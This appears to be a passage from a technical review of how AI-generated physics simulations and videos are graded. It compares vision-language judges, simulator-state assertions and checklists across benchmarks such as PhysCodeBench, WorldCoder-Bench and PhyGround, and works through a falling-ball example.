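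Reka's benchmark helps explain why judges fail. It has 600 pairs of simulated videos that are identical except for one violation of physics, such as an object that disappears, hovers or starts to move without a cause. Another 100 videos test for false alarms by showing an object that passes behind a screen and reappears normally. The model gets a separate question for each type of violation, and it gets credit for finding one only if it also names the right object and range of frames.

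Reka combines missed violations and false alarms into an F1 score, which reaches 100% only if a model makes neither kind of error. Scores ranged from 14% to 60.1%. GPT-5.5, which received the frames as separate images, scored highest.

When an object vanished near the edge of the picture, models often wrongly judged that it had left the scene, even if it was standing still or moving too slowly to have reached the edge. Gemini 3.1 Pro also missed a change of position if the object stayed in the first position for a long time and appeared only briefly in the second.

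Given a video with a hovering object, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that all the objects accelerated downwards in accordance with gravity. It described what should have happened instead of what did. Good knowledge of physics would make this error more likely. A judge that made it could report that the ball in output B speeds up, as falling balls normally do, even though the ball falls at constant speed.

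The same models did much better when they got each object's position in every frame as text. On the task with unexplained movements, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score by 141%. Reka concludes that the models know the physics but can't extract the facts from the picture.

For the falling ball, the text would contain heights like these:

| Time | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
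| 0.1 s | 0.95 m | 0.78 m |
| 0.2 s | 0.80 m | 0.56 m |
| 0.3 s | 0.56 m | 0.34 m |
| 0.4 s | 0.22 m | 0.12 m |

Subtracting consecutive values in the last column gives equal steps of 22 cm, which reveal B's error. In DominoBench, by contrast, exact coordinates barely improved Claude models' predictions of a chain reaction. A model making a prediction has to calculate everything that happens next, whereas a judge with the positions only has to compare numbers. This makes the circularity less serious than it first appears, since a judge doesn't need the ability that the benchmark tests. But it does need accurate positions, which a model that watches the video often doesn't have.

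Other evidence points to perception. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) reports that vision-language judges in the GeoPhys study detected violations at close to chance level, while a score calculated from a fixed image encoder's output did better without any training for the task. The images evidently contained information that the judges failed to use.

### Narrower questions and several judges

PhyGround shows how much the wording of a question matters. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade videos on the 1-to-5 scale with and without the benchmark's narrower questions about each law. They also tested asking the model to write out its reasoning before giving a grade.

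| Laws about | Human average | Law only | Law and reasoning | Narrower questions | Narrower questions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid bodies | 2.95 | 1.76 | 2.02 | 2.29 | 2.65 |
| Fluids | 3.57 | 1.86 | 1.99 | 3.29 | 2.84 |
| Light | 3.62 | 2.64 | 2.68 | 3.28 | 3.68 |

Narrower questions brought the judge's average score closer to the human average in all three groups, most of all for fluids. Adding written reasoning to these questions helped with solid bodies and light but hurt with fluids. With Claude Opus 4.7, adding reasoning made the judge more lenient, raising the average overall score from 14.5% to 34.3% above the human average.

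Gemini was too strict here, although Gemini models were far too lenient in ImplausiBench and Physion-Eval. A judge's bias therefore depends on the question, the scale and the videos, so a benchmark can't measure it once and subtract it. SimuScene, for instance, instructs the judge to answer "false" whenever the video doesn't settle a question, which may partly explain why the judge rejects more good videos than it accepts bad ones.

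Several models can also judge by majority vote. SimuScene does this in training with Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and GLM-4.6V, but not for its published test scores. If each model is wrong 16% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 7% of the time. Wang and colleagues report each model's agreement with people but not the majority's, so the actual improvement is unknown. Voting can't correct errors that the models share, and the models tested in Physion-Eval tended to accept flawed clips as realistic.

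### Judges trained for the task

TRAVL, a method developed by Motamed and colleagues, adds object tracking to a vision-language model. A tracking program follows small patches of the image through the video. When the model relates frames to each other, it can connect only patches on the same track, so it compares a ball with the same ball a moment later. The researchers trained the added parts on 3,482 videos with questions and answers, including generated videos whose errors people had described.

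The table gives results for LLaVA-NeXT when it only had to label ImplausiBench videos as plausible or implausible. The last column is Youden's J, calculated from the other two.

| Version | Real videos accepted | Violations detected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 10.0% | 9 |
| Trained on the same data without tracking | 45.3% | 83.3% | 29 |
| Trained with tracking | 57.3% | 84.0% | 41 |

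Training made the model a better judge, and tracking improved it further, mainly by reducing false alarms. But the trained version is still too quick to reject videos, calling 43% of real ones implausible. That many false alarms would be a serious problem with all-or-nothing scoring. Motamed and colleagues rightly point out that the original model's high score on real videos is misleading, because that model accepts nearly everything.

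Lin and colleagues trained PhyJudge-9B on PhyGround's human ratings of videos from seven generators and tested it on videos from an eighth, Veo 3.1. Its average scores differed from the human averages by 3.3%, compared with 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one clip, a teapot turns in front of a mirror. People gave the reflection 4.7 out of 5 and PhyJudge gave it 4, while Gemini gave it 1 for supposedly breaking the laws of reflection. PhyJudge's weights are public and fixed, so other researchers can repeat its grading exactly, which isn't guaranteed with a commercial model that its provider may change.

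The figure of 3.3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares averages. If people give one video a 1 and another a 5, a judge that gives them 5 and 1 matches their average exactly, as does a judge that gives both a 3. The test also reuses the scenes from training. All eight generators worked from the same 250 prompts, so PhyJudge could learn which scenes usually get low ratings and apply this to Veo 3.1 without examining the motion closely. A test that used new scenes and compared scores for individual videos would rule this out. Such a test matters because VideoPhy-2's trained scorer agreed less well with people on another set of videos.

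Human ratings also limit what a trained judge can learn. If raters don't notice that a ball in a training video falls at constant speed, the judge learns from their high ratings to accept the error. The simulated violations in Principia and Reka's benchmark avoid this problem because the program that creates each violation also supplies the correct label.

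## Assertions checked on the simulator's state

When the output is a program, the grader can run it and read positions and velocities directly. Vision-language models often fail when they have to estimate positions from a video. Software then checks assertions, which are conditions on these numbers, so the verdict doesn't depend on what a judge notices.

### Reading the state

Some graders query the physics engine at every time step. Others require the tested program to export its own record. *WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses such records for 168 tasks in which a model must write a solver, the part of a simulator that computes motion. In one task, a stack of ten bodies settles under gravity. The record contains 301 readings, one every 0.02 seconds. Each reading lists the position, velocity, orientation, spin and mass of every body, and the external force on it.

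Software then tests the record against three to five physical rules that the model wasn't given. One kind of rule compares forces with changes in momentum. For example, a 1 kg body that weighs 9.81 N and touches nothing must gain 0.196 m/s of downward speed between readings 0.02 s apart. Each rule gives a score from 0 to 1, depending on the size of the violation, and none requires a reference simulation.

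### Assertions for the three balls

For the ball dropped from 1 m, a grading program could work like this:

1. Run the simulation and record the ball's height and vertical velocity at every step.
2. Find the first bounce, when the velocity switches from downward to upward.
3. Fit a straight line to the velocities before the bounce. Its slope is the acceleration.
4. Find the greatest height between the first and second bounces and divide it by the drop height.

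In outputs A and C, the ball's downward speed is 0.98 m/s after 0.1 s, 1.96 m/s after 0.2 s and 2.94 m/s after 0.3 s, which gives a slope of 9.81 m/s². In output B, every reading is 2.2 m/s, so the slope is zero.

| Assertion | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first rebound reaches 0.6 to 0.95 of the drop height | 0.64, pass | 0.64, pass | 0.81, pass |
| The fitted acceleration is within 5% of 9.81 m/s² | 9.81, pass | 0, **fail** | 9.81, pass |
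| The ball leaves the floor no faster than it arrived | 3.54 after 4.43 m/s, pass | 3.54 after 2.2 m/s, **fail** | 3.99 after 4.43 m/s, pass |

The rebound assertion allows for different balls, but it can't detect an error in the fall. The acceleration check, which is similar to WorldBench's gravity test for videos, rejects only B.

Even these simple checks can fail a correct program if the grader chooses the wrong time window. Suppose the grader takes a reading every 0.1 s and mistakenly includes the one at 0.5 s, just after the bounce. A's ball is then moving upward at 3.07 m/s, and the fitted line gives an *upward* acceleration of 1.6 m/s².

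### Expert assertions and conservation checks

The first version of *PhysCodeBench* had 700 examples. The revised version has 1,200, of which 200 form the test set. Each example pairs a description of a scene with a program for the Genesis physics engine. Experts wrote 436 assertions for the test set, one to three per description. They saw only the descriptions, so they couldn't mistake the details of one program for requirements. A second expert checked that each assertion followed from the description.

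The rebound assertion above comes from this set, where it applies to a ball on a trampoline. Other examples are:

| Scene | Assertion |
|---|---|
| Cube on a slope | It moves within 10° of straight downhill and doesn't sink into the slope |
| Elastic collision of two spheres | Their final velocities are within 5% of the calculated ones |
| Four-legged table dropped on the ground | Exactly four legs touch the ground once it is at rest |
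| Raindrops on water | At least three ring-shaped waves form within 0.3 s of the first impact |

Separate conservation checks test general laws, mostly with a tolerance of 5%:

- **Momentum:** the total changes by no more than 5% during a collision.
- **Free fall:** the fitted acceleration is within 5% of *g*.
- **Energy:** an elastic collision keeps at least 95% of the kinetic energy, and an inelastic one loses an amount within a range set for the scene.
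- **Slopes:** the fitted acceleration is within 5% of *g*(sin *θ* − *μ* cos *θ*), where *θ* is the angle of the slope and *μ* the coefficient of friction.

For soft bodies and fluids, which lose energy in ways that are hard to track, the software checks weaker conditions. Energy must not appear from nowhere, velocities must stay bounded, and objects must not pass into each other.

The experts' own programs passed 430 of the 436 assertions (98.6%). In each of the six failures, either the assertion was too narrow or the expert's program was wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 23.8%. SMRF, a system that *PhysCodeBench* introduces, passed 70.6%. It combines three fine-tuned models, one that writes the program, one that repairs crashes and one that refines the result. Some systems ranked lower than others on execution and appearance but higher on assertions, so judging a simulation by its appearance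 is an unreliable substitute for checking its state.

The assertion score also depends on programming skill, because a program that crashes fails all its assertions. Without the model that repairs crashes, SMRF's pass rate drops from 70.6% to 52.8%. SMRF uses that model only when a program fails to run, so much of its advantage comes from getting programs to run.

The conservation results avoid this problem, since they include only programs that ran. They cover 102 scenes with rigid bodies and mechanisms.

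| Check | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SMRF |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 37.5% | 83.7% |
| Free fall and slopes | 40.2% | 85.0% |
| Energy, elastic collisions | 28.9% | 76.2% |
| Energy, inelastic collisions | 34.6% | 80.7% |

Genesis computes the collisions itself, so these failures are more likely to come from bad settings or code that interferes with the engine than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet getting the laws wrong. In one faulty program that the experts corrected, the coefficient of restitution was 1.4. A ball dropped from 1 m would then rebound to 1.96 m, and higher still on each later bounce. The language model that wrote the program may well have been able to state that a bounce loses energy.

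### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and *PhysCodeBench* limited every answer to 4,096 tokens, which held back models that reason at length before writing code. Three benchmarks from September and October 2026 have results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, much more recent models, though not the newest. None of these benchmarks uses the same assertions.

*Text2Sim* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models write Genesis simulations for 42 descriptions, with up to 30 trial runs for each. Model judges then compared the code, runtime records and video with the requirements in the description. *GPUPhysBench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a complete numerical method for each of 50 tasks, had them program it for a graphics processor, and used hidden numerical checks to test whether the results were correct. In WorldSolver, models get a description and a prepared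 scene, but they have to choose the method themselves and can't use an existing physics engine.

| Benchmark | What the model can rely on | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUPhysBench | a fully specified method | 100% | 100% |
| Text2Sim (physical score) | the Genesis engine and up to 30 runs | 88.6 | 86.6 |
| WorldSolver | a prepared scene, but no method or engine | 46.7% | 48.7% |

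Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 23.8% is therefore a poor guide to how current models would do on PhysCodeBench. The order of the three benchmarks suggests that implementing a given method is easier than choosing one, but other differences also matter. WorldSolver prompted models to save a working version early and make at most two rounds of corrections. About a fifth of their solvers produced no valid output and scored zero. The solvers that produced valid output averaged about 59% for both models. GPT-5.6-Sol was also the vision-language judge that gave half of that score, so its two-point lead over Claude Opus 5 means little.

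The fact that a program runs is weak evidence that it behaves correctly. *Beyond Executable Models* (2026) describes 38 hard tasks in Modelica, a language for modelling physical systems. On 21 of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 5, working in the general-purpose tool Claude Code, wrote code that ran but did not behave as required. With Pufibara, a system built for this kind of work, Sonnet 5 had four such failures.

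### Interactive worlds in a browser

*WorldCoder-Bench* (June 2026, later revised) applies state checks to programs that don't share a physics engine. In each of its 2,026 tasks, a model must write a web page containing an interactive 3D scene with the Three.js graphics library. About a third of the tasks are simulations of physical or chemical systems. The rest are mainly about visual effects or applications such as games and product displays.

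The grader can't query an engine here, so each program has to publish its state in an object called `window.__3D_STATE__`. The prompt lists the required fields. For a basketball game, they include the ball's position, velocity and speed, the number of shots, the score, and the current phase, such as "aiming" or "flying".

The grading software opens the page in a browser and performs a fixed series of actions, such as clicks and key presses. It records the state before and after each action and checks the change against conditions that experts wrote for the task. In the basketball game, for example, it could press the launch key and check that the phase changes to "flying" and the number of shots goes up by one. The model receives the list of required fields but not the actions, conditions or tolerances.

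GPT-5.4, which is no longer current, had the best score on each of three test sets:

| Test set | Tasks | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Core, selected for difficulty | 205 | 27.8% |
| Extended | 1,621 | 42.1% |
| Robust, variants of the Core tasks | 615 | 19.9% |

These scores are averages of partial credit. On the Core set, only nine of GPT-5.4's 205 programs passed every check. Its programs passed 66% of the checks on whether objects and controls were present, but only 26% of the transition checks, which test what happens after an action. The Robust set changes details such as gravity, the number of objects and the wording of the prompt. On this set, Qwen3.6-Plus's score fell from 25.3% to 13.5%, so a model's score on one version of a task can be a poor guide to how it does on another.

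### Testing the checks with broken programs

An assertion can be too lenient, like the rebound check that accepts output B. One way to find such assertions is to break a correct program on purpose and see whether it still passes. *WorldCoder-Bench* did this by deleting state updates, changing physical constants and connecting controls to the wrong events. If a broken program still passed, it revised the checks or dropped the task. Output B could serve as a broken version of A. It would pass the rebound check, which would show that a check for acceleration is also needed.

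Testing a check on broken programs doesn't reveal whether it is too strict. A check that accepts only the reference program catches every broken version, but it also rejects output C. Overly strict checks might explain why all nine models scored exactly zero on the nine tasks in the Core set's "creative" domain. *WorldCoder-Bench* attributes failures in this domain to incorrect generative logic, but it labels 89% of the failures it analysed there as wrongly structured state and none as misunderstood tasks.

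Testing for both problems requires correct variants as well as broken ones. Sun and colleagues made 36 faulty versions of nine reference programs, each with a small mistake such as a missing term or a flipped sign. All 36 failed. Sun and colleagues also rebuilt each reference program to round numbers differently, and all of these versions passed.

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of this kind, on a checker that reads equations instead of the state. The checker works with MOOSE, simulation software whose input files list each term of the governing equations, and compares those terms with an expert's version. It accepted all 962 rewrites that left the physics unchanged and flagged 1,286 of 1,313 changes to the physics. It left the other 27 unresolved rather than accepting them.

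When Song and colleagues applied the checker to three language models, between 41% and 60% of the input files that ran contained the wrong physics. The figure for the newer GPT-6 Sol was 68%, but it had only one attempt and ran with reasoning turned off. Reading the equations can also reveal errors that barely affect the result. Of 63 wrong files whose solutions could be compared with the correct one, seven differed from it by no more than 1%. An assertion with a 5% tolerance would probably miss those. However, the method needs an expert's equations for each task and a format that lists the equations term by term, unlike a Python program that moves a ball with a few lines of arithmetic.

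### How arbitrary the tolerances are

The exact tolerance often makes no difference to the verdict. Most of GPUPhysBench's checks compare a program's numbers with those of a reference. In the main test, the errors of correct programs were at most 0.6 times the tolerance, and those of wrong programs were at least 2.2 times the tolerance. Any limit between those values would have produced the same verdicts. In a repeat run, however, one program's errors fell within that range, reaching 0.88 times the tolerance on one set of inputs and 1.38 times on another.

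This works because Sun and colleagues prescribe the method, so all correct programs give nearly the same numbers. With an open-ended prompt, correct results can vary continuously. A regulation tennis ball dropped on concrete rebounds to 53–58% of its drop height, so a correct simulation would fail the assertion that requires at least 60%. PhysCodeBench's experts tried to avoid such cases by loosening the assertion or adding the missing detail to the description, but some of their choices are still hard to justify. A description such as "raindrops falling with ripple effects" implies ripples, but not three within 0.3 s.

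The same percentage tolerance can also be strict for one quantity and lenient for another. If both spheres leave an elastic collision 5% too slowly, they pass the velocity check. But kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed, so they keep only about 90% of their kinetic energy and fail the energy check. On a 30° slope with a friction coefficient of 0.30, a block accelerates at 2.36 m/s². Raising the coefficient to 0.32 lowers the acceleration by 7%, which is enough to fail the slope check.

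The right distance tolerance depends on the size of the scene. In a paddle-wheel scene, *PhysLoop* requires one ball to hit a blade and another blade to push a second ball at least 0.45 m. When the simulator doesn't report a hit, objects count as touching if they come within 4 cm of each other. This tolerance is reasonable for a large wheel, but with small objects it could count a near miss as a collision.

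### Expert time, access to the state and gaps in coverage

Five experts spent about 1,280 hours building the revised *PhysCodeBench*. They spent 700 of those hours checking and correcting programs, and 340 on assertions, preferences between programs, and labels. Each assertion took less than 47 minutes on average, since the 340 hours also cover the preferences and labels. Moving 120 of the test scenes to the MuJoCo engine took another 150 hours because experts had to write new reference programs and adapt the assertions. Once the assertions exist, though, software can apply them to any number of programs with almost no extra work.

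Assertions also require access to the simulator's state, so they can't be used on video generators. The state's reliability depends on its source. PhysCodeBench's software reads the engine directly, so a program can't easily misreport what happened. When a program exports its own record, the record can be wrong as well as the motion. If output B's program reported that no force acted on the falling ball, the ball's constant speed would satisfy a rule that compares the reported force with the change in momentum. The grader has to take gravity from the task description to catch the error.

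Even when the record is accurate, passing the assertions shows only that the checked conditions hold. Suppose a simulated ball falls at 9.81 m/s², rebounds to 0.64 m and then hangs in the air for half a second before it falls again. The simulation passes all three assertions in the table above because none of them covers the top of the bounce. An acceleration check for the whole flight would catch the error, but someone has to think of adding it. *PhysCodeBench* acknowledges that a simulation of a soft body or fluid can meet its general conditions and still differ from the description. Jiang and colleagues combine state checks with a visual score because no finite set of measures can cover every physical rule.

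The picture may also fail to match the state. A program can store a ball's correct height but draw the ball in the wrong place, leave it out or point the camera elsewhere. *WorldCoder-Bench* notes that checking what appears on the screen requires images recorded at the same time as the state.

### What a low score measures

For *WorldCoder-Bench*, researchers analysed 596 outputs that hadn't passed a single transition. They assigned the failures to main causes:

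| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| State with wrong or missing fields | 42.8% |
| Controls that don't change the state as they should | 40.8% |
| Misunderstood task | 2.7% |
| Violation of physics | 0.4% |

Wrongly structured state and broken controls therefore account for 83.6% of the main causes. This doesn't mean the models rarely get the physics wrong, as *WorldCoder-Bench* warns. A check on gravity, for example, needs the ball's velocity. If the program stores the velocity under the wrong name, or the launch key does nothing, the check fails before it can test any physics. The sample also leaves out programs that passed some transitions, where physical errors would be easier to detect.

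The prompts can also supply much of the physics. The basketball prompt gives the strength of gravity, the formula for the launch velocity and the fraction of its speed that the ball keeps when it hits the floor. A model that copies these correctly needs little physical knowledge. A low score on this task is therefore better evidence that the model struggles to write a complex interactive program to specification than that it misunderstands motion.

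A small experiment tested how much missing state objects lower the scores. Researchers completed the interface in 21 programs by Kimi-K2.5 and 15 by Claude Opus 4.6 that had left out the state object, then graded them again. The models' average scores on the Core set rose by only 1.9 and 1.4 points, but those averages cover all 205 tasks. If the incomplete programs had scored zero before, the repaired ones averaged about 19%, roughly the same as each model's other programs.

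The experiment didn't cover the more common problem of a state object that exists but has wrong fields or stale values. To measure physical understanding more directly, a grader could first check that each program's state is readable and its controls work, then report the pass rate on physical checks for only the programs that meet both conditions. As with SimuScene's pass rate on playable videos, easy tasks might be overrepresented among these programs, so the grader would also need to report how many it had excluded.

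## Checklists compared with the other grading schemes

Studies that compare checklists with other schemes differ in what they treat as the right answer. Some use human ratings, others plant known flaws in the outputs, and *WorldCoder-Bench* uses its own state checks. Most of these studies grade text or web pages, so their results only partly apply to physical simulations.

### Early results in favour of checklists

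Two methods from 2024 supported the use of checklists in grading text. One is TICK, by Cook and colleagues, in which a language model writes two to eight yes-or-no questions for each task and a judge uses them to evaluate the response. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) credits TICK with showing that such checklists can bring a judge's grades closer to human ones.

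*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared checklists with overall scores using 12 judge models. The judges graded summaries and dialogue replies on qualities such as fluency and coherence, either by giving a number on a scale or by answering a list of yes-or-no questions, with the share of "yes" answers as the score. Checklists raised the judges' average rank correlation with human scale ratings from 0.40 to 0.48 for summaries and from 0.48 to 0.55 for dialogue.

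Weak judges gained the most from checklists. On summaries, Mistral-Small went from 0.18 to 0.45, while GPT-4 Turbo only went from 0.51 to 0.52. Current judges are much stronger than either model, so they may gain little.

Checklists had a larger effect on agreement between judges. Across all 12 judges, Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two graders, rose from 0.19 to 0.48 on summaries. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical research questions, also reports that replacing free scoring with a fixed checklist raised the rank correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82, but there is no comparison with human experts yet. Judges can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all pass output B on a checklist with no question about its speed.

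### When a checklist helps

Furuhashi and colleagues tested whether every task needs a checklist. They had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways:

- with a basic prompt,
- with TICK's prompt,
- with a prompt that takes possible answers into account,
- with half as many questions as the basic version,
- with one and a half times as many,
- with a round of self-criticism and rewriting.

Eight judge models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, then graded two sets of text responses. The first had 885 pairs, and the correct choice in each was the response people had marked as better. The second had 250 responses that three experts had scored from 1 to 5, and the correct score for each was the experts' rounded average.

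Each judge first graded everything ten times without a checklist. It then used the checklist only where its ten verdicts varied by more than a set amount. In pairwise comparison, for example, a vote of seven to three might trigger the checklist, while nine to one might not.

Eight judges and six kinds of checklist gave 48 combinations. In pairwise comparison, using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of them, where chance would typically produce two or three. All 20 came from four of the judges, including GPT-4o. In direct scoring, none of the 48 differences was significant. No single kind of checklist was best for every judge, but six of the eight had their lowest pairwise accuracy with no checklist.

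The human scores may explain the lack of improvement in direct scoring as much as the checklists do. The experts' scores correlated at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones, whereas people agreed on more than 90% of the pairs. Furuhashi and colleagues also examined 204 questions that had moved the judge's grades away from the human ones, and found about 87% of them reasonable.

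Human scores may be more consistent for simulations than for the scored set, where 43 of the 50 tasks were open questions with no single standard for a good answer. A prompt for a bouncing ball is also open-ended, but whether the ball speeds up as it falls has a definite answer.

Selective use looks riskier for simulations than for text, because it relies on a judge being inconsistent when it needs a checklist. A judge that receives two frames per second may find nothing wrong with output B and pass it ten times out of ten, so it would never be given the checklist with the question about the ball's speed.

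The judges in this study also answered the questions first and then gave their own verdict. SimuScene instead calculates the verdict from the answers, so the study doesn't test all-or-nothing scoring.

### Checklists, free verdicts and scales on the same outputs

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested all-or-nothing checklists on security reports about invented computer networks. Of the reports, 24 were correct and 48 had one planted flaw each, such as a missing or made-up finding, so the test did not rely on human ratings. Three Claude models judged the reports.

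When the judges simply gave a verdict, they passed every correct report. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 also passed every report with a missing finding, because nothing in its instructions mentioned completeness. With six hand-written questions, it passed 96% of the correct reports and caught every flaw. With twelve questions that Claude Opus 5.5 had written, it again caught every flaw but passed only 4% of the correct reports. Many of these questions asked for things the task didn't require, such as advice on fixing a problem. (The hand-written questions had an advantage, because their author knew the planted findings.)

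Changing the judge changed these checklist results by only a few points. It had a much larger effect with a 1-to-5 scale on which only a 5 counted as a pass. On that scale, the same correct reports passed 12.5% of the time with Claude Haiku 5.5, 56% with Sonnet and 79% with Opus. Checklist results therefore depend less on the judge and more on whoever wrote the questions.

Asgari and colleagues repeated the test on 160 answers and summaries based on source texts. The ground truth for each was whether human annotators had found any unsupported statement in it. The last column gives Youden's J.

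| Grading method | Good outputs passed | Bad outputs caught | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free verdict | 81% | 88% | 69 |
| 3 questions | 78% | 93% | 70 |
| 6 questions | 56% | 96% | 52 |
| 10 questions | 41% | 95% | 36 |

A checklist of three questions did about as well as a free verdict, but a checklist of ten did much worse. When the judge read the same ten requirements as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75% of the good outputs, so most of the decline came from the rule that any "no" fails the output.

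To find out which questions cause such failures, Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each failed output equally among the questions it failed. Those questions get credit if the output was actually flawed and blame if it was correct. Each question's share is its Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result among contributors. The shares are equal because, if the judge asked the questions in random order, the first failed question would decide the verdict, and each failed question would be equally likely to come first.

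For example, on the nine-question checklist for the bouncing balls, B fails the question about covering more distance late in the fall and the question about leaving the floor no faster than it arrived, so each question gets half a credit. C fails only the question about a 64 cm rebound. That question gets all the blame and no credit, so it should be removed. B would pass only if both of the useful questions it fails were removed.

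This method needs some outputs with known verdicts. Without them, a model that reviews a checklist can make it worse. In one test, Claude Opus 5.5 kept adding requirements to a hand-written list until the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. SimuScene also has a model revise its checklists without such outputs, although people then check the lists for the test set.

### Web pages

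In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared free verdicts, multi-point scales and yes-or-no questions on 654 pairs of generated web pages. They checked the results against human experts' preferences between the two pages, with ties allowed.

When a judge graded each page separately, yes-or-no questions worked better than scales, raising agreement with the experts from 61% to 65% for GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 66% for DeepSeek-V3. When the judge compared both pages directly, the three methods did about equally well. GPT-4.1 reached 70% agreement when it used a scale to compare the pages directly, while people reached 85%.

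Furuhashi and colleagues found the reverse, with checklists helping in pairwise comparison but not in direct scoring. The two studies differ in their judges, their material and how they turned answers into grades, so neither result is a general rule. The experts who labelled WebDevJudge used the same kind of yes-or-no questions to choose the better page, which gives checklists an advantage and makes the lack of any clear benefit in direct comparison more convincing.

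Some of the judges' mistakes would matter for simulations too. One task called for a row of stars to rate a "Demonstration". The judges rejected a page that labeled the row "Presentation" instead, though people accepted it. A judge would make a similar mistake if it rejected output C because its ball doesn't bounce exactly like A's.

In a separate test of 502 specific functions, GPT-4.1 read the code and accepted 90% of the functions that worked, but 28% of all the functions it accepted didn't work. For an agent that tried out the pages, that figure was only 18%. However, the agent produced more false failures, rejecting 30% of the working functions, often because it failed to operate the page.

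### State checks against other graders

*WorldCoder-Bench* compares its state checks with three other ways of grading interactive 3D scenes, using 1,434 outputs from seven models. Page inspection checks elements such as buttons and labels, which contain almost no information about the 3D scene. A screenshot judge, GPT-5.4, grades a picture of the page. An exploring agent operates the page and reads its code in up to eight steps.

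The rank correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two graders rank all the outputs in the same order and −1 if their orders are opposite. Low-scoring outputs are those that scored below 30% on the state checks.

| Grader | All outputs passed | Low-scoring outputs passed | Rank correlation with state checks | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page inspection | 32.6% | 33.7% | −0.02 | 1 |
| Screenshot judge | 2.7% | 3.2% | −0.07 | about 50 |
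| Exploring agent | 49.7% | 45.6% | 0.11 | about 400 |
| State checks | not given | 0% by definition | 1 by definition | about 2 |

The other graders clearly disagree with the state checks, but this doesn't prove that the state checks are right, because the other graders were measured against them. *WorldCoder-Bench* acknowledges that the last row is true by definition and is not independent validation. If a game plays correctly but scores low only because its state has misnamed fields, the table counts the agent's decision to pass it as a mistake. Such cases could be common, since wrongly structured state was a leading cause of failure in this benchmark.

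The screenshot judge passed only about 39 of the 1,434 outputs, so its 3.2% isn't a sign of accuracy either. A judge that rejected everything would get a perfect 0%. The screenshot judge also passed low-scoring outputs slightly more often than the rest, as page inspection did. Only the agent passed low-scoring outputs less often than the rest, and only slightly.

The correlations may also be low because most outputs scored poorly on the state checks. The seven models averaged between about 17% and 28%, and it is hard for two graders to agree on how to rank similar outputs. An independent test would require people to use the programs and decide which ones work.

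### Agreement with people on programs and videos

*JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) includes such a test for ordinary web applications. GPT-5.5 operated generated applications in a browser and decided whether each met a list of fixed criteria. Two people labelled the same applications independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

The judge agreed with the final human label on 83.5% of 726 criteria, with a kappa of 0.65. In 15 tasks about presentation, it also chose between the generated page and a reference page, or called them equal, and it agreed with people on 13 of them (86.7%). With only 15 tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 96%, and these choices were about appearance while most criteria were about behaviour, so the higher figure doesn't show that pairwise comparison is more reliable.

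On the same benchmark, the rule for combining answers makes a large difference. Five coding models had an average task score of 87.7%, but only 51.5% of their applications met all the essential requirements. One finance application scored 90.5% even though it responded to a transfer of −5 dollars by prompting the user to confirm a transfer of 5 dollars.

Qiao and colleagues mark some criteria as mandatory. A core task passes only if it meets every mandatory criterion and at least 80% of all its criteria. This rule works well for the three balls, even if the list includes the bad question about a 64 cm rebound. Suppose the questions about speeding up and about the speed after the bounce are mandatory. B then fails, while C passes because it meets both and eight of the nine questions overall (89%). All-or-nothing scoring would reject C, and fraction scoring would give B 78%. The 80% threshold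 differs from all-or-nothing scoring only on longer lists. In about 87% of JoyFrontBench's core tasks, there are so few criteria that failing one puts the score below 80%.

Two benchmarks of generated worlds and simulations also report good agreement with people. In *WorldExam* (2026), a vision-language judge scored each output by the share of checklist questions it passed, and these scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human result on physical reactions. For WorldSolver, Jiang and colleagues had experts check the visual half of the score, which uses four criteria written for each task. The correlation between the judge and the experts was 0.73 on 231 cases, higher than the 0.62 between experts.

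In both tests, people saw only the selected frames that the judge saw. If those frames left out the ball's fall, neither the people nor the judge could detect that its speed stayed constant. The tests therefore show that the judge reads the frames much as people do, but they don't show that the frames are enough to judge the motion.

The results for WorldSolver don't show that the judge is better than an expert either. Only 40 cases had ratings from more than one person, so the correlation between experts could be from about 0.4 to 0.8. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes a related problem in studies that combine several people's labels into one. Combining labels removes some individual errors, which can make a judge seem as good as a person or better. With a fairer baseline, people did better overall on all three benchmarks in that study.

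### Strengths, errors and costs

The table shows how the five schemes grade simulations of a ball dropped from 1 m. Simulations A and C are correct, but in B the ball falls at constant speed.

| Scheme | What the grader sees | What to prepare | Errors on A, B and C | Typical false pass | Typical false failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference | The output and a known correct result | A reference for each task | Ranks B above C if it compares images or paths | Wrong motion that stays close to the reference | Correct motion that differs from it | Low once the reference exists |
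| Overall score | The video or code | A scale | May pass B | An error that is hard to see | A correct output graded by a strict judge | About one query per output |
| Pairwise comparison | Two outputs | One general question | Has to choose between A and C, and may miss the error in B | The better of two wrong outputs | The worse of two correct ones | Rises quickly with the number of outputs |
| Checklist | The video or code | Several questions for each task | Passes B if the questions cover only events, and fails C if one requires a 64 cm rebound | An error that no question covers | A correct output that fails one bad or misread question | One query, or one per question |
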